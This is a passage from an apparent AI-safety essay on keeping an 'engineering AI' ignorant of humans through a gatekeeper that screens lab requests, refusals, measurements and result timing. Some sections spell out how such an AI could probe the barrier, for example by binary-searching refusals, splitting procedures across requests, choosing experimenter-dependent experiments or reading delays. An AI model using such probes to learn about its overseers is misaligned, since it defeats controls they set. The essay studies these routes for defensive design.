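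- Eight people prepared the cell extract.
- Seven built the DNA template.
- Five mixed stock solutions.
- Eight loaded and unloaded the robots and did the remaining experiments by hand.
- Six monitored the laboratory remotely.
- Two wrote the robots' protocols.
- Four wrote the checking program and the code that connected it to the laboratory.

The list includes 40 people at Ginkgo, counting each person once and including those who prepared protein standards or supported the software. An outside company made the DNA in bulk. The list doesn't give hours, so it doesn't show what fraction of the work was manual, but any of these people could have affected the results.

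Other laboratories report similar limits. According to 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, AutoDNA stored data in DNA and read it back without error using 11,382 instrument operations, but people still restock its reagents and maintain its machines. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an AI called AutoLabs writes instructions for a chemistry robot, and a person reviews them before the robot starts. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the robot could fully carry out only two of five benchmark experiments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reviews several such laboratories and concludes that they do not amount to a general scientist that can work unattended.

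The timing of results from an automated laboratory can still reveal human working hours, because people make some of the repairs. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new materials through the night without anybody present. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots often can't recover by themselves, and the laboratory alerts a graduate student. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes how the student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. A jam will presumably last longer at three in the morning than at three in the afternoon. Automation makes such interruptions rarer, but it may also make them easier to notice, because results otherwise arrive regularly.

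The equipment was made for people. The A-Lab's researchers once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it. The finger doesn't affect the data, but conventions such as plates with 96 or 384 wells do, and so do programmers' choices. At Ginkgo, software discarded outliers from each calibration curve and then fitted either the raw values or their logarithms, whichever gave the smaller error. Another team could have chosen a different rule and reported slightly different titers from the same plates.

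Unlike a technician's slips, such choices affect every record in the same way. An AI comparing records from one laboratory would see no variation to explain, so the choices are harder to learn from. They are also harder for a tester to find. If two laboratories use the same robots and software, a swap test between them would miss whatever the programmers built into both, just as a comparison of human laboratories would probably miss the habit of incubating at 37 °C.

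A shared robot laboratory can add traces that a technician at a private bench would not leave. WKNO's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) reports that Ginkgo also does pharmaceutical, agricultural and government work. When the laboratory was busy, Smith and colleagues sometimes had to leave plates in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. They incubated other plates for only six hours, with shaking, depending on which instruments were free. They also found that titers vary with oxygen supply, which shaking probably changes. So another customer's order could have changed the amount of protein in GPT-5's wells.

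Red Queen Bio's scientists did nearly everything by hand, yet the records they sent to GPT-5 contained less information about the institution than the records Ginkgo sent later. Ginkgo's software routinely collected lot numbers, errors and times, and the researchers passed them on because they might be useful. A safer design would combine Ginkgo's robots with Red Queen Bio's short records and reserve the robots for one AI so that no other customer could affect its results. People would still have to buy the reagents, load the machines and repair them.

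## How can a laboratory request avoid describing the people who will carry it out?

An engineering AI's request form conveys information from people to the AI through its fields, units, options and limits. If the form offers volumes in multiples of 10 microlitres, a catalogue of named products and a spending limit in dollars, the AI can start learning about trade and money before it receives its first result.

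The formula for a clean channel doesn't cover this leak, because it compares result records for the same request, and the form arrives before any request. The simplest fix is to treat the form as the first record and apply the octopus test to it, by considering whether another species' laboratory, on the same planet and with the same chemistry, would have been just as likely to write it.

### Human conventions in existing protocol languages

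Laboratories already have formal languages for requests, but the fields in these languages are full of human conventions. The languages' designers wanted the same protocol to run on different machines and had no reason to hide information about people.

Autoprotocol is a language for laboratories that customers control remotely. The documentation of Autoprotocol (2021) lists five places to keep a sample: "ambient", "warm_37", "cold_4", "cold_20" and "cold_80". "Ambient" is the temperature of a room where people can work, "warm_37" is human body temperature, and the others are a refrigerator and two standard freezers. A request for DNA strands must choose one of four order sizes and one of three grades of purification, and an accompanying comment explains which extra options IDT, a DNA supplier, allows. The title of one sequencing instruction includes the company name Illumina. Autoprotocol's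 *Changelog* lists containers with makers' names and catalogue numbers, such as Corning 4513. A request can also identify a container by its number in what Autoprotocol calls "your organization's inventory".

The developers added a storage option at 35 °C in 2020 and another at −196 °C in 2021. An AI that saw new options appear could infer that somebody maintains the list, so the builders of an engineering AI should keep the request form unchanged for the whole project.

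SiLA 2 is a standard for communication between laboratory instruments and software. The example file in *Sila2 storage feature definition* (mcroissant, 2019) has an "Originator" field that names an organisation. XDL, a language for chemical synthesis, seems to carry less information about people. *PRISM* (2026) describes it as expressing operations such as heating or adding reagents without reference to particular hardware. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reports that chemists have used XDL to turn published recipes into automatic protocols, and these protocols probably keep any amounts and waiting times that the recipe's original author chose for convenience.

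*Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols* (Bartley, Beal and colleagues, 2023) presents LabOP, a language for protocols that either people or robots can carry out. One of its design requirements is to record when a protocol ran and which laboratory and personnel ran it, which is the opposite of what an engineering AI needs. But LabOP is still useful here because it lets a request describe equipment without naming a product. The example protocol specifies only a "96 well plate". A technician knows what to fetch, but a robot needs the brand specified, because plates from different makers differ slightly in shape. LabOP's software therefore searches the laboratory's inventory for a plate that meets the stated constraints. "96 wells" is still a trade convention, but a request could state a physical constraint instead.

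### Writing the request in physical terms

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes several layers between a scientific intention and a finished experiment: an abstract design, a formal protocol, a schedule, and commands for particular devices. An engineering AI needs to write only the abstract design. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar division. It first turns a written protocol into a graph of operations, materials and conditions, with no devices specified. It then translates the graph into a vocabulary of 26 standard actions, such as liquid transfer and incubation, and finally assigns the work to machines or people. An engineering AI could write something like this graph without ever seeing the later stages.

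For the DNA bars, the AI would write its request in four steps:

1. It states the materials and conditions as physical quantities, such as the sequence of each strand and the number of magnesium ions per water molecule (magnesium helps DNA to fold).
2. It gives a permitted range for each condition, and says how precisely it needs to know the yield.
3. It leaves out the procedure, so that the gatekeeper decides which tools to use and in what order.
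4. It replaces product names with properties that somebody can measure. A purification grade, for instance, becomes a minimum fraction of complete strands.

Physical quantities need units, and most units have a human history. The second began as a fraction of the Earth's day, and the Celsius scale depends on how water freezes and boils under the Earth's air pressure. Physicists and chemists already use atomic units, which are based on constants such as the mass and charge of the electron. Chemists of another species might well arrive at the same units. A request for a 60-nanometre bar could give its length as about 1,134 atomic units.

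Changing the units does not hide round numbers, though. Suppose the form offers cooling rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 °C per minute. The ratios are 1 : 5 : 10 in any units, and ratios built from factors of 2 and 5 suggest that whoever wrote the form counts in tens. A continuous range would be better. Its limits could come from a measurement, such as the equipment's fastest cooling rate, or from a random draw inside the true limits.

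The gatekeeper still has to pick a value within each range the AI permits, and a habitual choice such as 298 kelvin (25 °C) would leak information about humans just as an unrequested 37 °C would. A program could instead draw the temperature at random from the range and report it with the yield. The probabilities of the draw don't depend on who runs the laboratory, as the clean-channel condition requires, and the draw adds only a little scatter to the results.

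The table below compares two requests for the bars. The values are invented. The first version uses Autoprotocol's vocabulary where possible; for example, 25 microlitres is the default volume in Autoprotocol's instruction for heating and cooling. Both versions use familiar units for readability.

| Field | Before | After | What the change hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA strands | Smallest order size, high purification grade | Listed sequences; at least 90% of molecules complete | The sizes and grades that suppliers sell |
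| Container | 96-well plate | 24 separate samples, in vessels that bind less than 1% of the DNA | Plate formats agreed between equipment makers |
| Volume | 25 microlitres | Any volume that allows the required precision | Amounts that suit standard pipettes |
| Solution | Buffer with a catalogue number | 0.00021 to 0.00024 magnesium ions per water molecule; stated range of acidity | Product names |
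| Cooling | 65 °C to 25 °C, overnight | From 336–341 K to 296–301 K, over 11 to 19 hours | Round Celsius temperatures and the working day |
| Storage | Refrigerator at 4 °C | Any conditions in which less than 1% of the bars fall apart | Standard refrigerators |
| Measurement | Gel, with a named product for comparing sizes | Fraction of the DNA in correct bars, with a standard error of at most 0.02 | The laboratory's usual method |
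| Spending limit | 2,000 dollars | No such field | Money |

The second request takes more work to carry out, because somebody has to measure the purity of the strands instead of trusting a label. The listed properties may also leave out chemical information that the label carried. An expert can guess from a purification grade which impurities to expect, but "90% complete" doesn't specify what the other 10% is. The measurement field is also risky, because a bar that counts as correct on a gel may not count as correct under a microscope. An AI that does not know which one the laboratory used could mistake a change of method for a fact about DNA. Using one method for the whole project would avoid this.

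*Thoughts on Human Models* warns that explicit descriptions of a task usually leave out something people care about. The same is probably true of experiments, so a more abstract request would leave the gatekeeper with more gaps to fill and a stronger temptation to ask the AI what it meant.

### What a refusal reveals

In *LAP*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol through which AI agents would control laboratory instruments. They have not yet tested it in practice, but it specifies refusals in unusual detail. Each refusal has a code and enough context for the AI to change its plans. If another user has reserved the instrument, the AI learns who holds the reservation and when it ends. Other codes mean that a request would exceed a budget or that a hazardous step, such as a robot working near humans, needs an operator's approval. If a request is too vague, the instrument can return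 a question about whether the AI wants a "fine (0.01) or coarse (0.05)" step, and these options again differ by a factor of five. These details would help an ordinary AI scientist, but an engineering AI would learn a good deal about institutions from them.

A bare "no" can also reveal a lot, because the AI chooses what to ask. Suppose the gatekeeper rejects requests that cost too much, and the cost rises with the number of samples. The AI can find a limit anywhere from 1 to 1,024 samples with ten requests, by halving the remaining possibilities each time. If it repeated the search and found the limit jumping at regular intervals, it would have discovered a budget cycle.

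The alternative is a fixed envelope, a list of feasible operations that the builders write before the project starts and never change. Zhu and colleagues' design includes something similar, published physical limits for every instrument. In one of their examples, an X-ray instrument accepts starting angles from 5 to 120 degrees. An envelope that takes up 400 bits can reveal at most 400 bits about people, however many requests follow, and the builders can inspect all of it in advance. Case-by-case refusals can reveal up to one bit per request, with no limit on the total, on whatever subject the AI chooses to explore.

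A fixed envelope therefore seems clearly better, but it only works if the gatekeeper runs everything inside it, so it has to be narrow. Zhu and colleagues point out that steps that are safe separately can be dangerous together, such as making an air-sensitive material and then measuring it in the open air. A human reviewer could forbid just that combination, but an envelope with a separate limit for each field would have to rule out either air-sensitive materials or open-air measurements altogether.

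Forbidden materials are the hardest case. DNA suppliers commonly screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. If the gatekeeper passed on those refusals, the AI could gradually learn which sequences people fear, and publishing a list of forbidden sequences would reveal them immediately. Such a list fails the octopus test badly, because octopuses would have different diseases, and it also describes how to harm humans. It would be safer to permit only a small class of DNA, such as short strands that fold together with one approved long strand, although this would also exclude much harmless DNA.

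If a dangerous request fell inside the envelope anyway, the gatekeeper should refuse it and accept the leak.

### Experiments that depend on the experimenter

An AI that never received a refusal could still learn about people by choosing experiments whose outcomes depend on the people carrying them out, such as very long or fiddly procedures. An AI that looks for experiments it cannot yet predict may favour fiddly ones because their results vary so much, even if it has no interest in people.

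Suppose two technicians are equally likely to do the work, and one ruins 1% of steps while the other ruins 2%. If one ruined step spoils the experiment, the outcome of a one-step experiment provides about 0.0012 bits of information on which technician did it. A 40-step experiment succeeds 67% of the time with the first technician and 45% with the second, so its outcome provides about 0.037 bits, or roughly 30 times as much.

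Abstract requests help because they prevent the AI from asking for 40 pipette transfers, but it can still ask for a material that takes at least 40 to make. LabCompiler sends a human any group of steps that none of its 45 devices supports, so an AI using a similar system could bring in a person just by requesting something the machines cannot do. The gatekeeper could prevent this by accepting only work that machines can finish alone. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, this rule would have excluded three of the robot's five benchmark experiments.

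Nobody seems to have tested defences against this kind of probing in a real laboratory, so the costs below are rough calculations.

The most direct defence is to limit how complex a procedure can be. If each request has at most five steps, the leak in the example falls to about 0.006 bits. The AI might get around the limit by splitting the 40 steps into eight requests, each continuing with the material from the last. If the same technician did all the work, the eight results would reveal at least as much as a single result for the whole procedure, because that single result can be worked out from the eight. The gatekeeper would therefore also have to stop material from passing between requests, which would make some designs impossible to build.

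Fixing the batch size is a cheaper precaution. If every request contains exactly 24 samples, the AI cannot vary the number to learn how many fill a plate, or how many one person handles before a colleague takes over. A question that needs three samples will still occupy 24 places, and one that needs 30 will take two batches. The spare places can be used for repeat measurements, which make the yield figures more reliable.

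The gatekeeper could also make the AI commit to a series of requests before it sees any results. This would prevent it from following up a suspicious dip with an experiment designed to explain it, but also from following up interesting chemistry. Suppose the bars fall apart above some temperature, and the AI wants to locate that temperature to within one part in 1,024 of the permitted range. If it sees the results from each batch of 24 before planning the next, it can narrow the range 25-fold every time, so three batches are enough. If it must commit in advance, it needs 1,023 different temperatures, or 43 batches. Real searches are noisier and involve several conditions at once, so the exact ratio means little. But GPT-5 probably could not have progressed as quickly at Red Queen Bio or Ginkgo without using one round of results to plan the next.

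A reasonable compromise would be for the AI to commit to one large batch of experiments at a time. It could still adapt, but only between batches, and the gatekeeper could inspect each batch as a whole before any work on it began.

### What the format and range still reveal

In an online debate about STEM AI, a critic made a point like Kumar and Garrabrant's about puzzles, that the format and range of abstract science problems would probably reveal something about human technology and psychology. The critic still thought that restricting an AI to such problems was much safer than giving it everything. *Thoughts on Human Models* adds that an abstract task reveals more about people when they have tuned it to encode a problem that matters to them. The DNA bar is such a task, since somebody wanted a rigid bar of a particular size out of all the structures DNA can form.

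The "after" request has the same weakness. It concerns samples in water near 300 kelvin, 24 at a time, with yields accurate to about 0.02. An AI could reasonably guess that its makers live around liquid water and have fairly good instruments. These clues are mostly about technology and would be little help in manipulating anyone. The builders could obscure them by offering a wider range of temperatures than the AI needs, but only as far as their equipment allows. If the form allows nothing above 400 kelvin, the AI learns something about the laboratory, whatever units the form uses.

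## How do people show up in the measurements?

A result record can leave out every name, date and note and still depend on the people who produced it. In the DNA example, the record contains only 24 yields, but the last eight are a few hundredths low because a different technician prepared them. Biologists call this a batch effect, a systematic difference between measurements caused by who made them or by where, when or with which materials they were made.

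Batch effects are very common. According to *Propensity scores as a novel method to guide sample allocation*, Leek and colleagues (2010) found them in nine large public datasets, where up to 99.5% of the measured features correlated significantly with some technical detail of the processing. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes a study that reported more than 4,000 differences in gene activity between European and Asian participants. Akey and colleagues later found that most of the European data was two years older than the Asian data, so the year of measurement had probably caused the differences.

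Researchers study batch effects because these effects distort conclusions about biology. Nobody seems to have studied them as a way for an AI to learn about people, so the evidence has to come from genetics, animal research and medical imaging. Some of this evidence applies to an engineering AI much better than the rest.

### Why a technician's errors form a pattern

A technician who sometimes draws slightly too much liquid and sometimes slightly too little adds random scatter to the yields. A technician who always tilts the pipette and draws 2% too much shifts every yield in the same direction. Averaging over many samples reduces the scatter but not the shift, so repeating the experiment makes the shift easier to see.

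A technician's working speed leaves a different pattern. Suppose the finished bars fall apart while they wait for measurement, losing 0.001 of their yield per minute, and the technician loads one sample onto the gel every two minutes. The 24th sample waits 46 minutes longer than the first, so its measured yield is 0.046 lower. If the technician works twice as fast, the yield drops half as much from one sample to the next. A 30-minute lunch break produces a sudden drop of 0.03. An AI that saw only the yields could infer the pace and the length of the break, although it would have no reason to identify them as a work pace or a break.

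Pain research on mice provides the best-known measurements of how much the experimenter matters. Chesler and colleagues (2002) searched a large archive of heat-sensitivity tests on mice. According to *Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?*, the results depended on the season, the time of day, the number of mice in a cage and the order of testing. The person who ran the test mattered even more than the animals' genes, which the researchers wanted to study. *Bridging the Translational Divide in Pain Research* reports that the first mouse an experimenter tests from a cage takes longer to withdraw its tail than the cagemates tested after it.

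*Structured evaluation of rodent behavioral tests used in drug discovery research* lists possible reasons why experimenters differ. They may interpret the instructions differently, have more or less experience with animals, or be nervous around rodents. Traces of cat odour also stress rodents, so pain scores could depend on whether the technician has a cat at home.

The same review cites Sorge and colleagues (2014), who found that rodents felt less pain when a male experimenter was present, but not when a female one was. Smell seems to be at least part of the cause. *Effects of inter-individual variability in experimenters’ sensitivity and training on behavioral assessment* suggests that even clothes a man wore the day before could produce the effect. That study found no difference between how men and women scored the animals' symptoms, but its raters did the scoring afterwards and never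 came near the animals. The effect is also not entirely reliable, since rats in *Sex-specific stress and biobehavioral responses to human experimenters in rats* responded inconsistently to T-shirts that a man had worn.

Mice are unusually good at detecting people, including by smell. A technician can affect DNA in a tube only through physical quantities such as volumes, times, temperatures and contamination, so the differences between technicians are probably smaller than in mouse experiments and easier to control. An engineering AI that designs materials has little need for animal experiments, so its builders could leave them out of the list of permitted requests.

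### Recognising a hospital from its images

Institutions leave patterns too, and the clearest demonstrations come from medical images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to tell which of three American hospital systems had taken a chest X-ray. It correctly identified the source of 99.95% of new images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.59% from Indiana. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no mistakes in 6,254 images.

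One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but the network did not need it. In a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions of an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The two departments at Mount Sinai used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with light and dark reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand after the network had succeeded, so a gatekeeper who reads the records to find such patterns may miss them.

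The networks also used which hospital a patient came from to make better predictions. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia using data from 10,000 patients at Mount Sinai and 10,000 at NIH, and varied how common the disease was in each group. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

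| Share of patients with pneumonia | AUC on new patients from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a strong predictor of who was ill, the network did much better at the hospitals in its training data and worse elsewhere, even though it hadn't been trained to learn about hospitals. An engineering AI could pick up on laboratories or technicians in the same way.

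Three years later, *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) found similar patterns in stained tissue slides from a large public cancer archive. Networks recognised which institution had submitted a slide with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 across cancer types. A network that saw only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explained little of this. Each institution preserves, stains and scans tissue in its own way. Standard methods for evening out the colours reduced the AUC, but the average stayed above 0.85 for every method and every cancer.

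Newer and much larger models still have this problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten general-purpose models for tissue images. For each of 2,000 small images, it identified the 50 others that a model represented most similarly. In nine of the ten models, these 50 were more likely to come from the same medical centre than to show the same type of cancer. A simple classifier using one model's features identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer with 83%. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 20 models. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, it found that the origin of most images could be recovered from every model.

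Developers can also try to remove information about the hospital from the AI's representations. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, penalised an X-ray network for features that let a second network recognise the source, much as the forum post on censoring representations had proposed. A simple classifier's accuracy at telling two hospitals apart fell from 98.9% to 85.0%, where guessing would give 50%. A more sophisticated classifier might have recovered more of this information. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Extra training made every tested tissue model less sensitive to the medical centre, with almost no loss of accuracy, though models that were already good improved less.

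An AI that receives 24 yields, one per sample, has far less to work with than the classifiers Zech and colleagues trained on X-rays. Even after they shrank the X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, each image contained about 50,000 numbers. They also told most of the classifiers which hospital each training image came from. An engineering AI would have no such labels, but I find that only partly reassuring because labels are not always necessary.

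When de Jong and colleagues plotted the images by similarity, without labels, one model's images formed almost perfect clusters by medical centre. An AI could find such clusters without knowing what a hospital is.

The gatekeeper should therefore turn each gel image into a yield and send the AI only the yield. Without the raw image, the AI may find it harder to recognise a failed experiment. The chemistry agent, for example, recognised one from mass spectrometer data.

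### Skin, hair and stray DNA

People also leave parts of themselves in samples. Keratin, a protein in skin and hair, is a familiar contaminant in protein mass spectrometry, and human DNA can get into a tube in the same way. Unlike a technician's habits, these traces carry information about what humans are made of. They also occur in every laboratory where people work, so a swap test could easily miss them.

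For the DNA bars, the danger depends on the measurement. A speck of skin might lower a yield slightly, but the AI could learn almost nothing about people from that. If the AI asked for the sequence of every DNA molecule in the tube, the results might include fragments of a technician's genome. Gloves and enclosed robots reduce the contamination, but it is more dependable to have the gatekeeper report only the amount of each requested strand and discard every other sequence. The AI would then miss some real chemistry, such as an unexpected product that forms when two strands join.

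### Shuffling and pooling the DNA bars

Suppose the second technician's yields are 0.03 too low and every yield also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the original arrangement, this technician prepares variants 17 to 24, so the dip always appears in those variants.

For every request, the gatekeeper can have a program draw a new random list that assigns 12 tubes to each technician and sets the order of work. No position on the list then belongs to either technician, and the AI cannot predict from its request which yields will come out low. The experiment by Zech and colleagues gives this some support. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did where it was trained, so it had apparently stopped relying on the hospital.

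Shuffling turns the technician's shift into scatter but does not remove it. The standard deviation of each yield rises from 0.02 to 0.025, so the AI needs about 56% more repeats to reach the same precision. A plot of the yields would show a single hump even if the AI repeated one variant many times, because two equal groups form separate peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, and here they are 1.5 apart. A subtler analysis of enough repeats could still detect the two groups.

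The program should assign individual tubes to technicians, not whole requests. If different technicians handled two identical requests from the AI, the average yields would differ by 0.03, about five times the standard error of the difference, and the AI would probably notice. If each technician handles 12 tubes from each request, both averages contain the same mixture of their work.

Pooling goes further by having both technicians prepare all 24 variants, then combining equal amounts of the two versions of each variant before measuring the yield. Every yield is then 0.015 too low, so the difference between the technicians no longer affects any comparison between variants. The AI also can't attribute sample 17 to one technician, because both prepared it.

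Pooling does not remove an effect of order, however. If both technicians work from variant 1 to variant 24, the last variant waits longest in both sets. If one of them worked backwards at the same speed, a steady loss over time would affect every variant's average equally. A fresh random order for each technician is less exact but also protects against losses that are not steady.

Pooling also hides accidents. If one tube of a variant has a yield of 0.80 and somebody ruins the other, the pool gives 0.40, and the AI may abandon a good design. It would be safer to have three people prepare the variant, measure the tubes separately and report the median, which one ruined tube can't change much. This triples both the preparation and the number of measurements.

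The shared shift of 0.015 remains, and it changes when the staff changes. If technicians' personal shifts have a standard deviation of 0.02, the shift of a pool from four randomly chosen technicians has a standard deviation of 0.01. Halving that again would take 16 technicians, and pooling cannot remove an error that all technicians make.

### Standards, rounding and error bars

A calibration standard can remove some of these shared errors. The gatekeeper adds a reference design with a known yield to every batch, and the technicians prepare it exactly like the others. If the reference should give 0.80 but gives 0.76, the gatekeeper multiplies every yield in the batch by 0.80/0.76, so a measured 0.57 becomes 0.60. This is right if careless work lowers every yield by the same proportion. If it lowers every yield by a flat 0.04, the true figure is 0.61 and the corrected one is 0.01 too low.

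The reference also has a random error, and the correction passes the same error on to all 24 variants. With a single reference tube, this would create a new batch effect about as large as the old one. Sixteen reference tubes would cut the error to a quarter, but would take up most of a second batch.

The gatekeeper should not send the AI the reference results. The chemistry of the reference never changes, so any change in its yield is information about the laboratory, and a long series of yields would come close to a record of the staff's activity. Ginkgo sent GPT-5 results of this kind in the later steps of that project.

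Rounding yields reduces what any one record reveals but does little against an AI that collects many records. If the gatekeeper rounds to the nearest 0.1, a shift of 0.03 usually doesn't change the reported value. But about 30% of yields lie close enough to a rounding boundary for the shift to push them across it, and each of those changes by 0.1, so the average change over many different yields is still 0.03. An AI could also choose designs whose yields lie near a boundary, where a small shift has the largest effect. Rounding makes real differences of a few hundredths between designs just as hard to see as the shift.

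Reporting only one estimate per variant, with an error bar, hides individual tubes, outliers and the order of work. But the error bar still measures how consistent the technicians are. At Ginkgo, copies of the same mixture became more consistent after the staff acted on problems that GPT-5 had reported, and an AI could have detected that change from the error bars alone. The gatekeeper could instead repeat each measurement until it reaches the precision that the AI requested, then report that precision even if the actual precision is slightly better. It would also have to hide how long the AI waits, because that depends on the number of repeats.

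### Why correcting the numbers afterwards is risky

Statisticians have developed many methods for removing batch effects from finished data. The simplest subtracts each batch's average from every measurement in it. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, explain why this can go wrong, using the model

Y = α + β<sub>j</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub> + ε.

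For the DNA bars, Y is a measured yield, α is the overall level, β<sub>j</sub> is the effect of design j, γ<sub>i</sub> is the effect of technician i and ε is random error. The gatekeeper aims to remove γ from the data the AI uses to estimate β.

In the original arrangement, it is impossible to separate the technicians' effects from differences between the designs, because only one technician prepared each design. Suppose variants 17 to 24 are 0.05 better on average than the others, but the second technician, who prepared them, lowers their yields by 0.03. The raw yields then show an advantage of 0.02. Subtracting each technician's average reduces that advantage to zero, which removes the real improvement along with the technician's effect.

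More advanced methods estimate the effects of the technician and the design together, and remove only the technician's. They need some overlap between technicians and designs, and can still mislead if the overlap is uneven. Suppose the first technician prepares five tubes of design A and one of design B, and the second prepares one of A and five of B. Only comparisons within one technician's work are free of the technician's effect, so by the formula of Nygaard and colleagues, the 12 tubes give less information than seven would in a balanced experiment. The corrected data still looks like a comparison of six tubes with six, and the true standard error is about 34% larger than the one calculated on that basis. Using ten times as many tubes in the same proportions would not change that percentage.

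Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. After correction for batch differences with ComBat, a widely used program, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the two drugs, but only 11 did when the researchers accounted for the batches within the analysis itself.

Recent results with hospital images are also disappointing. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) applied ComBat to the features of six tissue-image models, in 48 combinations of model, method and dataset. ComBat was supposed to help, but it lowered a combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 combinations and raised it in 14. On average, the score fell by only 0.63 percentage points.

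Nygaard and colleagues recommend balancing the design from the start, so that every batch contains every group in the same proportions. Shuffling and pooling achieve this balance for the DNA bars. Where balance is impossible, it is sounder to estimate the effects of designs and technicians together in a single analysis, which requires a list of who prepared each tube. An ordinary AI scientist could do that analysis itself, but for an engineering AI the gatekeeper has to do it, keep the list, and send only the estimated yields, with error bars that allow for the uncertainty about the technicians.

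## What do delays and supplier substitutions reveal?

Even if a gatekeeper corrects the yields for every difference between technicians, the timing of the results and the materials used can still reveal information about people. A public holiday can delay a result without changing it, and a shortage overseas can lead the lab to use a different solvent.

### What turnaround times show

Suppose the DNA bars take three working days. If a request arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday, the result is ready at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, 56 hours later. If it arrives at 9 a.m. on Thursday, the result takes 104 hours because of the weekend. An AI that logged its requests would find that the pattern of delays repeats every 168 hours. Longer delays at the same time each year would point to holidays. Delays that grew when the AI sent more requests would point to a queue, and a new request that overtook an older one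 would suggest that somebody sets priorities.

Shipping times also reflect suppliers' working hours. GFS Chemicals (2026), a manufacturer in Ohio, promises to ship common laboratory chemicals the same day if it processes the order by noon Eastern time, and the next business day otherwise. An order processed at 12:01 p.m. on a Friday therefore ships three days later, on Monday.

Hospital records show how much information timing can carry. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. It tried to predict whether a patient would be alive three years later from the result of a test or from its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient last had the same test. For 174 kinds of test, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and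 race alone. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%).

The time of a white blood cell test can reveal a doctor's judgement. Among patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. Doctors rarely order the test in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is seriously ill.

Agniel and colleagues recorded when doctors ordered the tests, not how long the results took, so their figures don't apply directly here. An engineering AI chooses its own experiments and learns nothing from the time of its own request. But people in the laboratory may hurry an experiment that looks promising, repeat a measurement that looks wrong or put off a tedious one. The AI could then learn from the timing of results which designs impress people, which is the sort of knowledge Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep from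 it. Handling requests strictly in order of arrival would remove much of this signal.

Exact times also make records distinctive. Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining*, examined 12 public event logs, which are software records of each step in a process and when it happened. They warn that such logs can also reveal the staff's productivity and work schedules. One log followed 1,049 patients with suspected sepsis through a Dutch hospital. Four randomly chosen steps and their exact times singled out every patient. (The data's owners had shifted the true times before publication to protect the patients.) When the researchers rounded the times to the day, four steps singled out only 31% of patients. When they removed the times but kept everything else, even complete records singled out only about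 37%.

An attacker needs outside knowledge about a real person to identify them this way, and an engineering AI would lack that knowledge. The study is more useful here as a measure of how much detail an exact time adds and how much of that detail rounding removes.

### How many bits fit into a delay?

The delay cannot reveal more bits about the human variable than its own entropy, the average number of bits needed to record it. If there are N possible delays, the entropy is at most log<sub>2</sub> N, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely. For a result that arrives within a week, the gatekeeper could choose among three kinds of delivery:

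- **The exact minute.** A week has 7 × 24 × 60 = 10,080 minutes, and log<sub>2</sub> 10,080 ≈ 13.3 bits.
- **One of seven daily slots.** The limit is log<sub>2</sub> 7 ≈ 2.8 bits.
- **A fixed deadline, missed 1% of the time.** The AI sees only whether the result is on time, so the limit is 0.01 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.99) ≈ 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits.

Real delays would reveal less than these limits, since much of the minute-to-minute variation is random. However, the deadline figure is an average. A missed deadline could carry up to log<sub>2</sub> 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and an on-time result only about 0.01. The calculation also assumes that the AI can't influence how often the laboratory is late. If the AI found a kind of experiment that missed half its deadlines, each result could carry a full bit.

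An AI with no clock to measure delays can still see the order in which the results of several outstanding requests come back. Five results can arrive in 120 different orders, so their order can carry up to 6.9 bits of information.

### Fixed release times and what they cost

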